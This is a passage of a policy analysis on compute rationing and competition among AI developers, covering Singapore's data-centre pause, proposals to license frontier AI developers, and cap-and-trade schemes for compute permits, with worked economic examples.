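Capacity also differs from use. Malaysia's data centres together drew only 434.5 MW at the end of 2024 (The Star, *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul*, 2025).

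AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the Singapore pause at $35 billion, but the pause alone probably doesn't account for all of it. According to *再过半年，东南亚最大的机房群就不在新加坡了* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, industrial land costs $600 to $900 a square foot in Singapore and $17 to $33 in Johor, and electricity costs about twice as much in Singapore. For a 50 MW load running all year, the difference in electricity prices alone comes to about $50 million. Johor would have attracted large data centres anyway once AI increased demand for them. Two years into the pause, it still had almost none, though new sites take time to build.

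Several of the firms that gained most in Johor had also won capacity in Singapore. DayOne has arranged 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion) of financing for data centres in Johor (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Microsoft has also invested in Johor, and ByteDance is the main tenant of a site there with room for about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Singapore's limit therefore did not stop large companies from expanding, but a small firm that wanted one building near its customers had fewer choices.

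Johor is also becoming harder to enter. Malaysia has been rejecting nearly 30 percent of data-centre proposals because of their water and power use, according to The Star's *Malaysia prioritising high-value Ai data centre, says BMI* (2026). It has also stopped accepting new projects unrelated to AI. The Edge Singapore quotes BMI, a research company in the Fitch group, as expecting the higher barriers to "favour large established players over new entrants". Companies without an American parent also need an American export licence for advanced chips in Johor.

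### Rents and vacancy

The property firm CBRE has figures for Singapore from before and after the pause. At the end of 2017, customers occupied 91 percent of rentable space and operators charged $282 to $326 a month per kilowatt, according to CommercialGuru's *S’pore retains status as Asia Pac’s biggest data centre market*. w.media's *Hyperscale, AI drive APAC’S DC growth amid power, regulatory constraints* (2026) gives the figures for early 2026.

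| Market, early 2026 | Vacancy | Average monthly rent per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2% | $403 |
| Hong Kong | 18% | $295 |
| Tokyo | 6% | $280 |
| Sydney | 4.5% | $188 |

Vacancy in Singapore fell from 9 percent to 2 percent. The change in rent is less certain because CBRE's 2017 figures could be in American or Singapore dollars. The middle of the range rose by about a third if they were in American dollars, roughly as much as American consumer prices, and by more than three-quarters if they were in Singapore dollars. Cushman & Wakefield reported vacancy of 1 percent in 2024 and 4.9 percent in mid-2026, so the shortage may have eased a little.

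Data-centre capacity in Singapore rents for $123 more per kilowatt per month than in Tokyo, where construction costs are higher. On 50 MW, that comes to about $74 million a year, which gives a rough idea of what an award is worth. Not all of this is scarcity rent, because customers also pay for Singapore's cables and regional head offices, and rents are higher in Hong Kong than in Tokyo even though Hong Kong has plenty of empty space. The agencies did not ask applicants to bid money for their awards, but collected part of the rent in other forms, such as research partnerships and expensive green fuel, so it is hard to tell how much the winners kept.

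The limit has helped companies that already owned data centres in 2019, even those that entered neither competition, by raising occupancy. Fitch expects the tight market to keep favouring existing operators, because new supply is small and takes years to arrive.

### How much this has to do with AI developers

Singapore's awards cover buildings and power. The holders may install any kind of computer and rent out the capacity to anyone, including AI developers. Digital Realty says its new site is for customers running AI models and other heavy workloads. None of the five leading American developers won capacity directly, but the winners include Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI, and ByteDance, which trains its own large models.

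The amounts are also small for frontier AI. An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 280 MW would run roughly 215,000 of them, about an eighth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips might double that. Much of the space will go to banks, shops and ordinary cloud services. AI made up about 13 percent of the world's data-centre workload in 2025, and less in Asia, according to CBRE's *2026 Asia Pacific Data Centre Trends & Outlook* (2026). Developers can also train abroad, so Singapore's limit cannot have decided who reached the frontier.

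The shortage could still affect smaller AI companies, many of which rent computing power from neoclouds, young firms that fill rented data-centre space with AI chips. CBRE reports that landlords in the region tend to prefer tenants with stronger finances, especially where lenders are paying for the building. With 2 percent of space empty, landlords in Singapore can choose their tenants, and neoclouds are likely to be their last choice. CBRE sees better prospects for neoclouds in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. If a government capped data-centre power across a whole continent, neoclouds could not turn to neighbouring countries, and the small developers that depend on them would be the first affected by the shortage.

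## Proposals to license frontier developers

Export licences and Singapore's awards cover chips and buildings, so they affect most AI developers only through their suppliers. Other proposals would require developers themselves to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. These proposals generally don't limit the number of licences. If they entrench the leaders, they would do so mainly through cost, delay and official discretion.

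### Altman's proposal

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforces safety standards and can revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so OpenAI and others suggested basing the threshold on training compute instead. Developers could still have bought any number of chips without a licence, but would have needed one to train a model above the threshold.

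Congress did not create the agency. A late-2024 U.S. Senate bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it also did not pass.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tied licensing much more closely to hardware. Governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of the newest chips only if it accepted oversight of its training runs. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expected the oversight to tighten over the years in four areas:

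1. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as researchers already do for some dangerous biological experiments.
2. They would have to protect their models from increasingly capable thieves, and in the end from foreign intelligence services.
3. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. They might also send cryptographic puzzles to random chips, since a chip that was busy with a secret training run would answer late.
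4. Regulators would decide whether a developer could release a finished model, on the basis of independent tests.

Belfield proposes extending the same bargain to countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country without a certified system of AI regulation could not import the newest chips, so a developer's access would depend on its government's record as well as its own.

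Belfield was not worried that the rules would shut out small firms, because frontier training was already beyond them. A run in 2030 might take tens of millions of H100s and hundreds of billions of dollars, which no start-up or university could raise, so the rules would bind only the five to ten largest companies and their partners. Belfield admits that better algorithms, or methods for training across scattered sites, would weaken this argument. Moreover, the challengers that matter most for competition are companies rather than universities, and companies such as Moonshot trail the leaders by months with much less hardware.

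The last of Belfield's four institutions would deliberately reduce the number of frontier developers. The United States and its allies would build a joint public-private project for frontier training, which would gradually absorb the remaining projects. Companies in the partnership would be safe from competition, and those left out would have no licence to apply for.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would license

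On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and license the systems below it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It is H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, according to Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a petition that supports it.

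The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as advanced if its training took 10²⁵ operations or more. After the pause, any company that built or sold such a system would need a charter from the department.

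Press accounts differ on what else would need approval. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would submit plans before starting work and need final approval before public release. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), mentions only approval before release. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes credentials a laboratory would need to work on advanced AI. These accounts are consistent if the company needs a charter and each new system also needs approval. A newcomer would then face official review when it entered the field, when it planned a model and when it released one.

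None of these accounts describes a permit to buy or own chips, but the bill does involve hardware. Its threshold is measured in computing operations, and Wilkins reports that the department would get complete access to developers' infrastructure, including data centres. The sponsors also want export controls to help stop superintelligence abroad. A cloud company could apparently keep buying chips and renting them out without a charter, so the burden would fall on the developers who use them.

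The pause could help or hurt the leaders. If they could keep selling their existing models, they would have the market to themselves while nobody could launch a better one, as existing television stations did during the freeze of 1948 to 1952. But firms working below the threshold and foreign developers could keep improving their models. The ban on superintelligence might also narrow the leaders' advantage, because they would reach the legal limit first and the others could catch up.

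The department would have wide discretion. Wilkins writes that the secretary could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Violators would risk up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist. Large companies have lawyers to help them comply with such rules, but the risk might lead the founders of small companies to work on something else.

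The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters expect to try again under the incoming Democratic majority.

### Two other bills

Sanders had already introduced a bill that applies directly to hardware, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or expanding AI data centres until Congress passed safety laws, and restrict chip exports to countries without comparable laws. Of these proposals, the moratorium would probably entrench the owners of existing hardware most. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a developer that needed more would have to rent it from them or from someone abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres, companies could build across the strait in Johor, but an American moratorium would affect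 the country that has received most of the world's new compute.

Senate negotiators have drafted a milder bill. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block is less of a barrier than a licence, because a slow government review doesn't hold up a release unless the law also requires developers to wait for it. Replacing many state laws with one federal law would also save firms with few lawyers the most, relative to their size.

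### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments and does not ration anything. It names six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The six companies in the accord are the five American developers with the most compute and their main chip supplier, so for now the leaders bear a cost that their smaller rivals avoid. A company outside the accord can still buy chips, train models and sell them. Smaller rivals could face the same cost if large customers began to insist on the same audits, or if Congress made them compulsory for everyone.

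### The case against licensing

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he objected that a licence is first of all an act of exclusion. Broadcasters accepted duties to serve diversity, competition and fairness in return for their frequencies. Over the decades the industry got those duties weakened or removed but kept its protection from competitors. Its profits gave it political influence, which it used to defend the arrangement. Wheeler expected the leading AI companies to do the same with an AI licence, which he called a "golden ticket".

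The record of broadcast hearings supports the claim about duties, since the FCC rarely checked whether winners kept their promises. The claim about profits depends on scarcity, which most AI licensing schemes would not create. The FCC's three million licences include amateur radio licences, which anyone can get by passing an exam. These have no resale value and have not entrenched anyone.

Wheeler wanted a new agency to set standards for all AI providers instead. His model was the FCC's limits on radio emissions from electronic goods. But those limits are close to an uncapped permit, since makers must meet the FCC's requirements before selling their goods and any number of makers can qualify. Wheeler's standards would also apply to small developers, whom Altman's threshold would have exempted, so his approach could burden newcomers more unless the agency kept the standards very simple.

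In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models, and that this might make AI more dangerous. If thousands of products run on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, it can reject the same person everywhere. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may talk about and could influence the opinions of millions of users. They preferred to have academics, companies and non-profit groups build and test leading models, arguing that security experts find more flaws when they can work in the open.

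Narayanan and Kapoor also regarded the lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Altman and Smith led companies that stood to gain, but support from the leaders doesn't prove that they want protection, just as Microsoft's opposition to the Diffusion Rule didn't prove that the rule would have hurt it. According to Fortune, by September 2026 Elon Musk was also among the industry leaders who wanted more government oversight. His AI business had the least compute of the five American frontier developers, and a company that is behind may want rules that slow the others down.

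Both critiques also argue that licences would be easy to evade. Wheeler compares freely available models to pirate radio, and recalls shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any government could police everyone able to train a model. If they are right, licences could shut out honest competitors but miss the people they were meant to stop, because a start-up that needs investors, customers and a cloud contract will obey the law, while a criminal group or a foreign state may not.

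### Whom a threshold would catch

Belfield responds to the charge of entrenchment by arguing that a high threshold affects only firms that can easily afford to comply. Belfield had in mind a threshold that would start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, and rise over time.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs ten times as much, about $140 million.

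| Training budget, all spent on one model | Operations it buys | Licence needed at 10²⁵? | Licence needed at 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| $100 million | 7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| $10 billion | 7 × 10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

A company that spent $100 million on training would stay under Belfield's threshold but not the bill's. In practice it would spend much of its budget on experiments and failed runs, so its final model would be smaller than the table suggests. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover firms with budgets hundreds of times smaller than the leaders'.

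Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Cheaper chips push more small firms over a threshold measured in operations. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a firm build a more capable model while staying under the threshold. This helps challengers, but it also means that models as dangerous as those the law was written for would eventually need no licence, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor thought a threshold would help for a few years at most. If a regulator raised the threshold to spare small firms, it would stop covering those models sooner.

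### What compliance would cost

Belfield expects compliance costs to be a small fraction of development costs but gives no figure. The $20 million a year assumed earlier would pay for sixty specialists at $300,000 each and some outside testing. The table compares that budget with other assumptions.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Share of a $10 billion training budget | Share of a $100 million training budget |
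|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.02% | 2% |
| $20 million | 0.2% | 20% |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 50% |
| $5 million plus 1% of the budget | 1.05% | 6% |

A fixed cost always burdens the smaller company a hundred times more heavily. Belfield is right about the larger one, which would hardly notice even $50 million. In the last row, most of the work grows with the size of the developer, for instance because regulators ask for more tests of larger models, and the smaller company's burden is about six times heavier. Security would be hard to scale down in this way, because Belfield's highest standard is protection against foreign intelligence services, and defending a small company's model against them costs nearly as much as defending a large company's.

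A 20 percent burden is serious but would not decide who reached the frontier. The larger company starts with 100 times the budget, and after both have paid $20 million, it has about 125 times as much left to spend on chips. A challenger whose budget tripled every year would make up the loss in less than three months. The cost matters more to a company that grows more slowly or competes by spending little. If investors would put up $100 million for a specialised model but not $120 million, the licence would stop the project.

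Waiting for a licence could cost a developer more than the paperwork. A developer that rents $100 million worth of chips a year loses about $8 million for every month they stand idle, so a three-month wait would cost more than a year of compliance at $20 million. A large developer also has to wait, but it can use the chips to train another model or serve its customers in the meantime. A firm deadline for decisions would remove much of the smaller developer's disadvantage, provided officials could not pause it whenever they asked for more information, as they can with American export licences.

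### Licences without a limit

Defenders of licensing can also reply that a licence anyone can qualify for produces no scarcity rent. If the department gave a charter to every company that met its rules, a charter would be worth no more than the cost of getting one. A leader would gain nothing by collecting charters, so it would not have the incentive to outbid rivals that distorted some spectrum auctions. Applicants would not be competing with each other, so they would have less reason to make extravagant promises than the broadcasters did.

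That reply is sound as long as officials approve everyone who qualifies. The United States sets no fixed limit on the number of export licences, yet BIS approved only about a quarter of the AI chips that companies had asked to sell to China. Buyers also go without the chips while they wait for a decision. Belfield's version has a further complication. The newest chips are scarce even without licensing, so keeping some firms out of the queue would leave more chips for the approved ones, probably at lower prices.

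Licences could also favour closed models over open ones, however many the government issued. The agency Altman proposed could withdraw a licence, and the Sanders-Casar department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models throughout their life cycle. A company can comply by changing or switching off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, it cannot change or withdraw copies that others may have made. Unless the rules made an exception, developers of open-weight models above the threshold would have to stop publishing them or leave the American market.

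Those developers are some of the leaders' strongest competitors. A charter requirement for selling advanced AI might also cover American cloud companies that offer Chinese open models, depending on how the department defined a sale. If it did, American businesses could lose access to Kimi and its rivals even if nobody had refused Moonshot a licence.

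## Proposals to auction or trade compute permits

A licence that anyone can qualify for creates no scarcity rent, but it doesn't limit the total amount of AI computing either. Three proposals from 2026 would cap that total and let companies buy and sell the right to compute. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, notes that regulators rarely use trading outside the environment and natural resources, and lists taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences among the exceptions. No government has tried permit trading for compute, so the evidence comes from economic theory, worked examples and the history of spectrum.

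### What the three designs would cap

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Chipmakers send chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries audit the data centres that hold them, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario.

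In the scenario, the participating countries cap growth in their total production of robots and compute at fourfold a year in the 2030s. Governments auction permits to build robots or compute, and companies can trade them freely. The computing power of AI chips sold has recently been growing about 2.5-fold a year, but without the cap, AI systems and robots would expand production much faster than fourfold. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute, about 300 times the world's compute at the end of 2025. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, about half of American GDP in 2025.

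In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes a narrower cap, on the compute developers use for high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cap only the running of models for customers, because they think a cap on training would harm research. They aim to reduce emissions and help small companies and academics. Each company would receive free "AI Allowances", measured in units of power, and could sell any it did not need.

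| | Plan A | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Production of compute and robots | Compute for high-stakes training | Power for running models |
| How companies get permits | Sale to the highest bidder | Auction | Free, by formula |
| Who needs them | Anyone building compute or robots | Developers whose runs count as high-stakes | Companies above a compute threshold |
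| Who gets the money | Citizens, as a dividend | Public bodies, for audits and safety work in countries that lack them | Companies that sell their surplus |

### Two formulas for free permits

Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways to calculate free permits. One, grandfathering, uses the formula A = γ × H, where A is the number of permits a company receives, H is its past use in a baseline period, and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that the regulator lowers over time. If γ is 0.9 and three incumbents used 40, 30 and 20 units in the baseline period, they receive 36, 27 and 18 permits. An entrant that used none receives none.

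Benchmarking sets the number of permits a company receives, A, with the formula A = O × B × C. O is the company's output, which for AI would be the number of operations it runs. B is the benchmark, the power allowed per operation. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish past violations or monopolistic conduct. If B is 0.9 permits per unit of operations and C is 1, incumbents that run 40, 30 and 20 units again receive 36, 27 and 18 permits, but an entrant that runs 10 units receives 9.

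Benchmarking is therefore better for newcomers, and Bornstein and Bedi choose it. But the total has risen from 81 permits to 90. If the regulator applies the formula as written, the number of permits grows with the industry, without a cap. To keep a firm cap, the regulator would have to scale down everyone's permits as newcomers arrived.

### Why free and auctioned permits can have the same effect

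In 1972 the economist David Montgomery proved that a competitive permit market reaches the same result however the government initially distributes the permits. A company that uses a free permit gives up the price it could have sold it for, so it faces the same cost as a company that has to buy one. Both use a permit only if it is worth more to them than that price.

Suppose the three incumbents would use 40, 30 and 20 units and the entrant 10 if permits were free, and each company cuts that use by 1 percent for every $1 million a permit costs. The government issues 81 permits, which is exactly how many the companies together want at $19 million each.

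| Company | Free permits under grandfathering | Units used, under either method | Cash if permits are free | Cash if the government auctions them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 36 | 32.4 | +$68 million | −$616 million |
| Second | 27 | 24.3 | +$51 million | −$462 million |
| Third | 18 | 16.2 | +$34 million | −$308 million |
| Entrant | 0 | 8.1 | −$154 million | −$154 million |

The entrant pays $154 million to its rivals under grandfathering, or the same amount to the treasury under an auction. The method of allocation doesn't change how much anyone computes, but it makes a $684 million difference to the largest company.

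Montgomery's result holds only if a company's free permits don't depend on what it does now. If the regulator updated the baseline every year, a company could get more permits next year by using more this year, which would encourage overuse. A fixed baseline avoids this, but keeps rewarding companies for the position they held when the scheme began.

### Cash and market power

The result also assumes that companies can borrow for any project worth doing. If nobody will lend to the entrant, it drops out, the price falls to $10 million, and the incumbents use 36, 27 and 18 units. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 3,000 with the entrant to about 3,580 without it.

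An entrant without money loses under either method, but free permits widen the gap between it and the leader. At $10 million each, 36 free permits save the largest incumbent $360 million, which it could spend on chips, engineers or price cuts that a challenger could not match. This would not matter if every company could borrow freely, because each would already have funded its profitable projects.

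Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that when one company is large enough to move the permit price, it behaves like a price-taker only if its free permits equal the number it would use in a competitive market. If it gets more, it keeps the price up by selling too few, and if it gets fewer, it keeps the price down by buying too few.

In the example, the largest company receives 36 permits and would sell 3.6 of them in a competitive market. Its most profitable choice is to sell only about 2.6, which raises the price per permit from $19 million to $20.7 million. That distortion is small, but the company in Hahn's model is concerned only with the permit market, whereas a leading AI developer also competes with the buyers of its permits. If the leader refused to sell any, the price would rise to $25 million, and the entrant would pay $188 million for 7.5 permits instead of $154 million for 8.1. Refusing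 would earn the leader only about $19 million less than its most profitable choice, so even a modest foreclosure value could make it worthwhile.

Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years, as carbon markets often do. Saving smooths price swings, but it also lets a leading developer keep permits off the market without having them expire.

Carbon markets suggest that governments often give in to pressure for free permits. Bornstein and Bedi note that the schemes in the European Union, China, California and South Korea distribute allowances free, partly to keep companies from moving abroad. They expect AI companies to threaten to move too, which is why their own design has no auction. A compute scheme that began with auctions might face the same threat.

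### Would small companies profit from selling permits?

Bornstein and Bedi argue that efficient small companies could sell their surplus permits to wasteful large ones and use the money to grow. Under benchmarking, a company's surplus is O × (B × C − E), where E is the power it uses per operation, so the surplus depends on the company's size as well as its efficiency.

| Company | Operations (O) | Power per operation (E) | Free permits if B = 0.9 and C = 1 | Permits needed | Surplus |
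|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, very efficient | 5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Small, average | 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Large, fairly efficient | 40 | 0.8 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 4.0 |

The efficient small company does better relative to its size, so the claim can hold. But the large company earns four times as much from its permits, and the average small company has to buy permits. Large companies are also more likely to beat the benchmark because they can afford the newest chips and design their own data centres. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

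Their example of an efficient challenger is DeepSeek, which they say matched leading models at a fraction of the cost while American export controls limited its access to chips. DeepSeek did this largely by designing models that need fewer operations. The benchmark measures power per operation, so it would not reward this. A company that answered the same questions with half the operations would need half the power but also receive half the permits. A benchmark based on power per answer would reward better algorithms, but the regulator would have to decide when two answers were equally good.

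Bornstein and Bedi also prove a theorem about how much companies would compute. A company chooses x, the number of operations it runs in a year. Its loss from poor performance is 1/xᵏ, where k is a positive constant, so more operations mean better performance. Each operation costs a to run, and permission for one operation trades at a price b. With free permits for F operations, the company earns b × (F − x) by selling what it doesn't use, or pays that amount if it uses more than F. Its best choice is

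x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

The scheme reduces computing, because without it b disappears from the formula and x is larger. F does not appear in the formula, which agrees with Montgomery's result that the number of free permits a company receives doesn't affect how much it uses.

The free allowance, F, does determine whether the company gains. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company runs 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. It gains only if its free permits cover more than about 8.3 units, or 83 percent of what it would run without the scheme. A company with no free permits is much worse off. Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that a company gains only when its allowance is large enough, but newcomers are the least likely to have a large one.

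The model also takes the permit price as given. If every company received 10 units and wanted to use 7.1, they would all try to sell and the price would collapse. Payments between companies cancel out, so in this model the companies cannot all gain from the scheme. In practice they could all gain if the cap let them charge customers more, and those with the most customers would benefit most.

The theorem treats F as fixed, but benchmarking ties it to output. Each extra operation earns the efficient small company in the table 0.9 permits and uses 0.7, so the company gains permits by computing more. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of using a two-year average of output, which would delay this effect but leave fast-growing companies short of permits. If a start-up ran 1 unit two years ago, 3 last year and 9 this year, its permits would be based on an average of 2. It would receive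 1.8 permits and, even at 0.7 per unit, need 6.3.

Most academics and the smallest start-ups would fall below the compute threshold, so they would receive no permits to sell. They wouldn't need permits to run models themselves, but many pay to use larger developers' models, and those developers could pass on the price of permits.

### Risk weights and the size of the developer

Christoph would multiply each developer's permit requirement by a risk factor, so safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of training and leave more for others. A cap of 100 permits would allow 125 units of training if every developer had a factor of 0.8, but only 67 if every developer had a factor of 1.5. The regulator would enforce the rules with random audits and rising penalties.

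The discount is worth more to developers that train more. Christoph gives no values for the factor, so suppose that permits for 10²⁶ operations cost $50 million before weighting, and that a developer can lower its factor from 1.5 to 0.8 by spending $20 million a year on security and testing.

| Training compute in a year | Permits at a factor of 1.5 | Permits at a factor of 0.8 | Gain after spending $20 million on safety |
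|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | $22.5 million | $12 million | −$9.5 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | $75 million | $40 million | $15 million |
| 10²⁷ operations | $750 million | $400 million | $330 million |

On these assumptions, the safety spending saves more than it costs above about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A smaller developer would spend less by paying the higher price, so it would be less safe than the leaders and have higher costs per operation. The disadvantage would shrink if evaluators adjusted their tests to the developer's size, or if the threshold for a high-stakes run were high enough to exempt small developers.

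A newcomer has no safety record, so the regulator would have to choose its starting factor. A high factor would make newcomers pay the most, but a low one would tempt established companies to train models through new subsidiaries. Developers of open-weight models would probably also get a high factor, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

Christoph's scheme would rely on evaluations the regulator could repeat, whereas the FCC's broadcast hearings relied on applicants' promises. But the D.C. Circuit's warning that applicants will fake whatever an agency rewards would still apply, and a large developer can spend more on learning what evaluators look for. Christoph also worries that developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold.

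### Who would reach the frontier under Plan A

The AI Futures Project expects Plan A to spread AI development among more companies. Developers would have to publish their algorithms, and governments would set a slowly rising ceiling on capabilities, which would give other companies time to catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who doesn't agree with everything in the plan but praises its push for transparency and wider access.

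Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objected that Plan A "creates state-administered scarcity rents" and gives governments dangerous power over research. The project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that more companies would reach the frontier and that outsiders could check regulators' decisions because the evidence would be public. In the comments, one of Plan A's authors called cap-and-trade "the maximally libertarian way" to regulate compute. Krier is right that a binding cap creates rents, but most of the rent would go to the public because Plan A sells the permits instead of giving them away.

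The two sides also disagree about how much published algorithms would help challengers. Krier cites Epoch AI's finding that algorithms have mattered less relative to compute since about 2018. If that is still true, a rival that knows the leader's methods also needs comparable compute, and the permit market determines whether it can get it. The ceiling on capabilities weakens this objection, because extra compute could not produce a model above the ceiling, but it could still run more copies. In the scenario, AI systems as good as top human experts do most of the work, so a company with ten times the compute has roughly ten times the workforce.

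A sale to the highest bidder would not stop the leading developers from buying most of the permits. The authors predict that AI companies will be the "single biggest winners" in an economy transformed by AI, although they think Plan A would greatly reduce those companies' profits in the short run. One of them also wrote that the plan does not depend on full transparency and could work with a weaker version. If companies shared less research, there would be less reason to expect challengers to catch up. A newcomer would also need a licence to receive chips, so money alone would not be enough.

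In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that Plan A's permits would work like a tax on compute and robots whose proceeds go equally to everyone. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before building. But a small group would still own the machines, and only the income would be shared. The model covers inequality between people, not competition between developers, so it cannot show how many developers would survive.

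The dividend could make concentration harder to reverse, because voters who depend on permit revenue might oppose a looser cap or a limit on holdings that kept out the richest bidders. Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for deflation. Similarly, Hazlett and Muñoz argued that rules favouring monopoly raise the price of spectrum licences.

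Plan A might eventually extend permits to ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, the plan might call for cap-and-trade for consumer chips, a redesign to prevent AI training on them, or both. Small developers that train on consumer chips might then need permits too.

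### What compute permits could borrow from spectrum

The most direct safeguard would be a cap on the share of permits one company may hold. In the example with 81 permits, suppose the cap is 35 percent. The largest company can then hold only about 28 units instead of 32, and the price falls from $19 million to about $12 million. The entrant gets 8.8 units for about $107 million, and the HHI falls from 3,000 to about 2,870. The drawback is that the largest company has to give up units that are worth more to it than to the companies that get them. To be effective, the cap would have to count saved permits and rented compute. Otherwise, a developer could get around it by renting from several cloud companies.

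Set-asides for newcomers would work much faster than they did in spectrum, where new frequencies become available only occasionally. If the permitted stock of compute quadrupled in a year, three-quarters of the next year's permits would be new, and reserving 10 percent of those for newcomers would give them 7.5 percent of the total. Experience with the American C block spectrum auction suggests that the government should not sell reserved permits on credit, and should take back permits that their holders don't use. The government would also need to limit resale to the leaders for at least a few years.

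Short permits would reduce the money an entrant has to raise at the start. At a constant annual price, a ten-year permit could cost up to ten times as much as a one-year permit. An idle one-year permit would waste only one year of capacity, whereas much of the C block went unused for almost ten years. Investors in data centres need longer terms, so one compromise would be to sell most permits for the life of the chips, which is a few years, and auction the rest annually. Short permits would fit Christoph's cap, which applies to a fixed period, better than they would fit Plan A's permits to build.

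The design of the auction could also help newcomers. A developer that needs permits for a whole training run gains little from winning half of them. This exposure problem made American spectrum auctions risky for new national networks. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a plan to sell computing time through combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages, such as an uninterrupted stretch of time. Auctionomics, the firm of the FCC auction designer Paul Milgrom, is working on it with the trading company OneChronos. The same method would let a newcomer bid for a full set of permits and pay nothing if it lost. Sealed bids, which helped a newcomer win a licence in Denmark, would make it harder for leaders to outbid a challenger at the last moment.

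Permits would not guarantee access to chips. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that start-ups can sign contracts for chips and then lose them because someone else offers more. A newcomer with a reserved permit could still end up without chips unless its cloud provider had to honour the contract.

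## Whether permits make developers more careful

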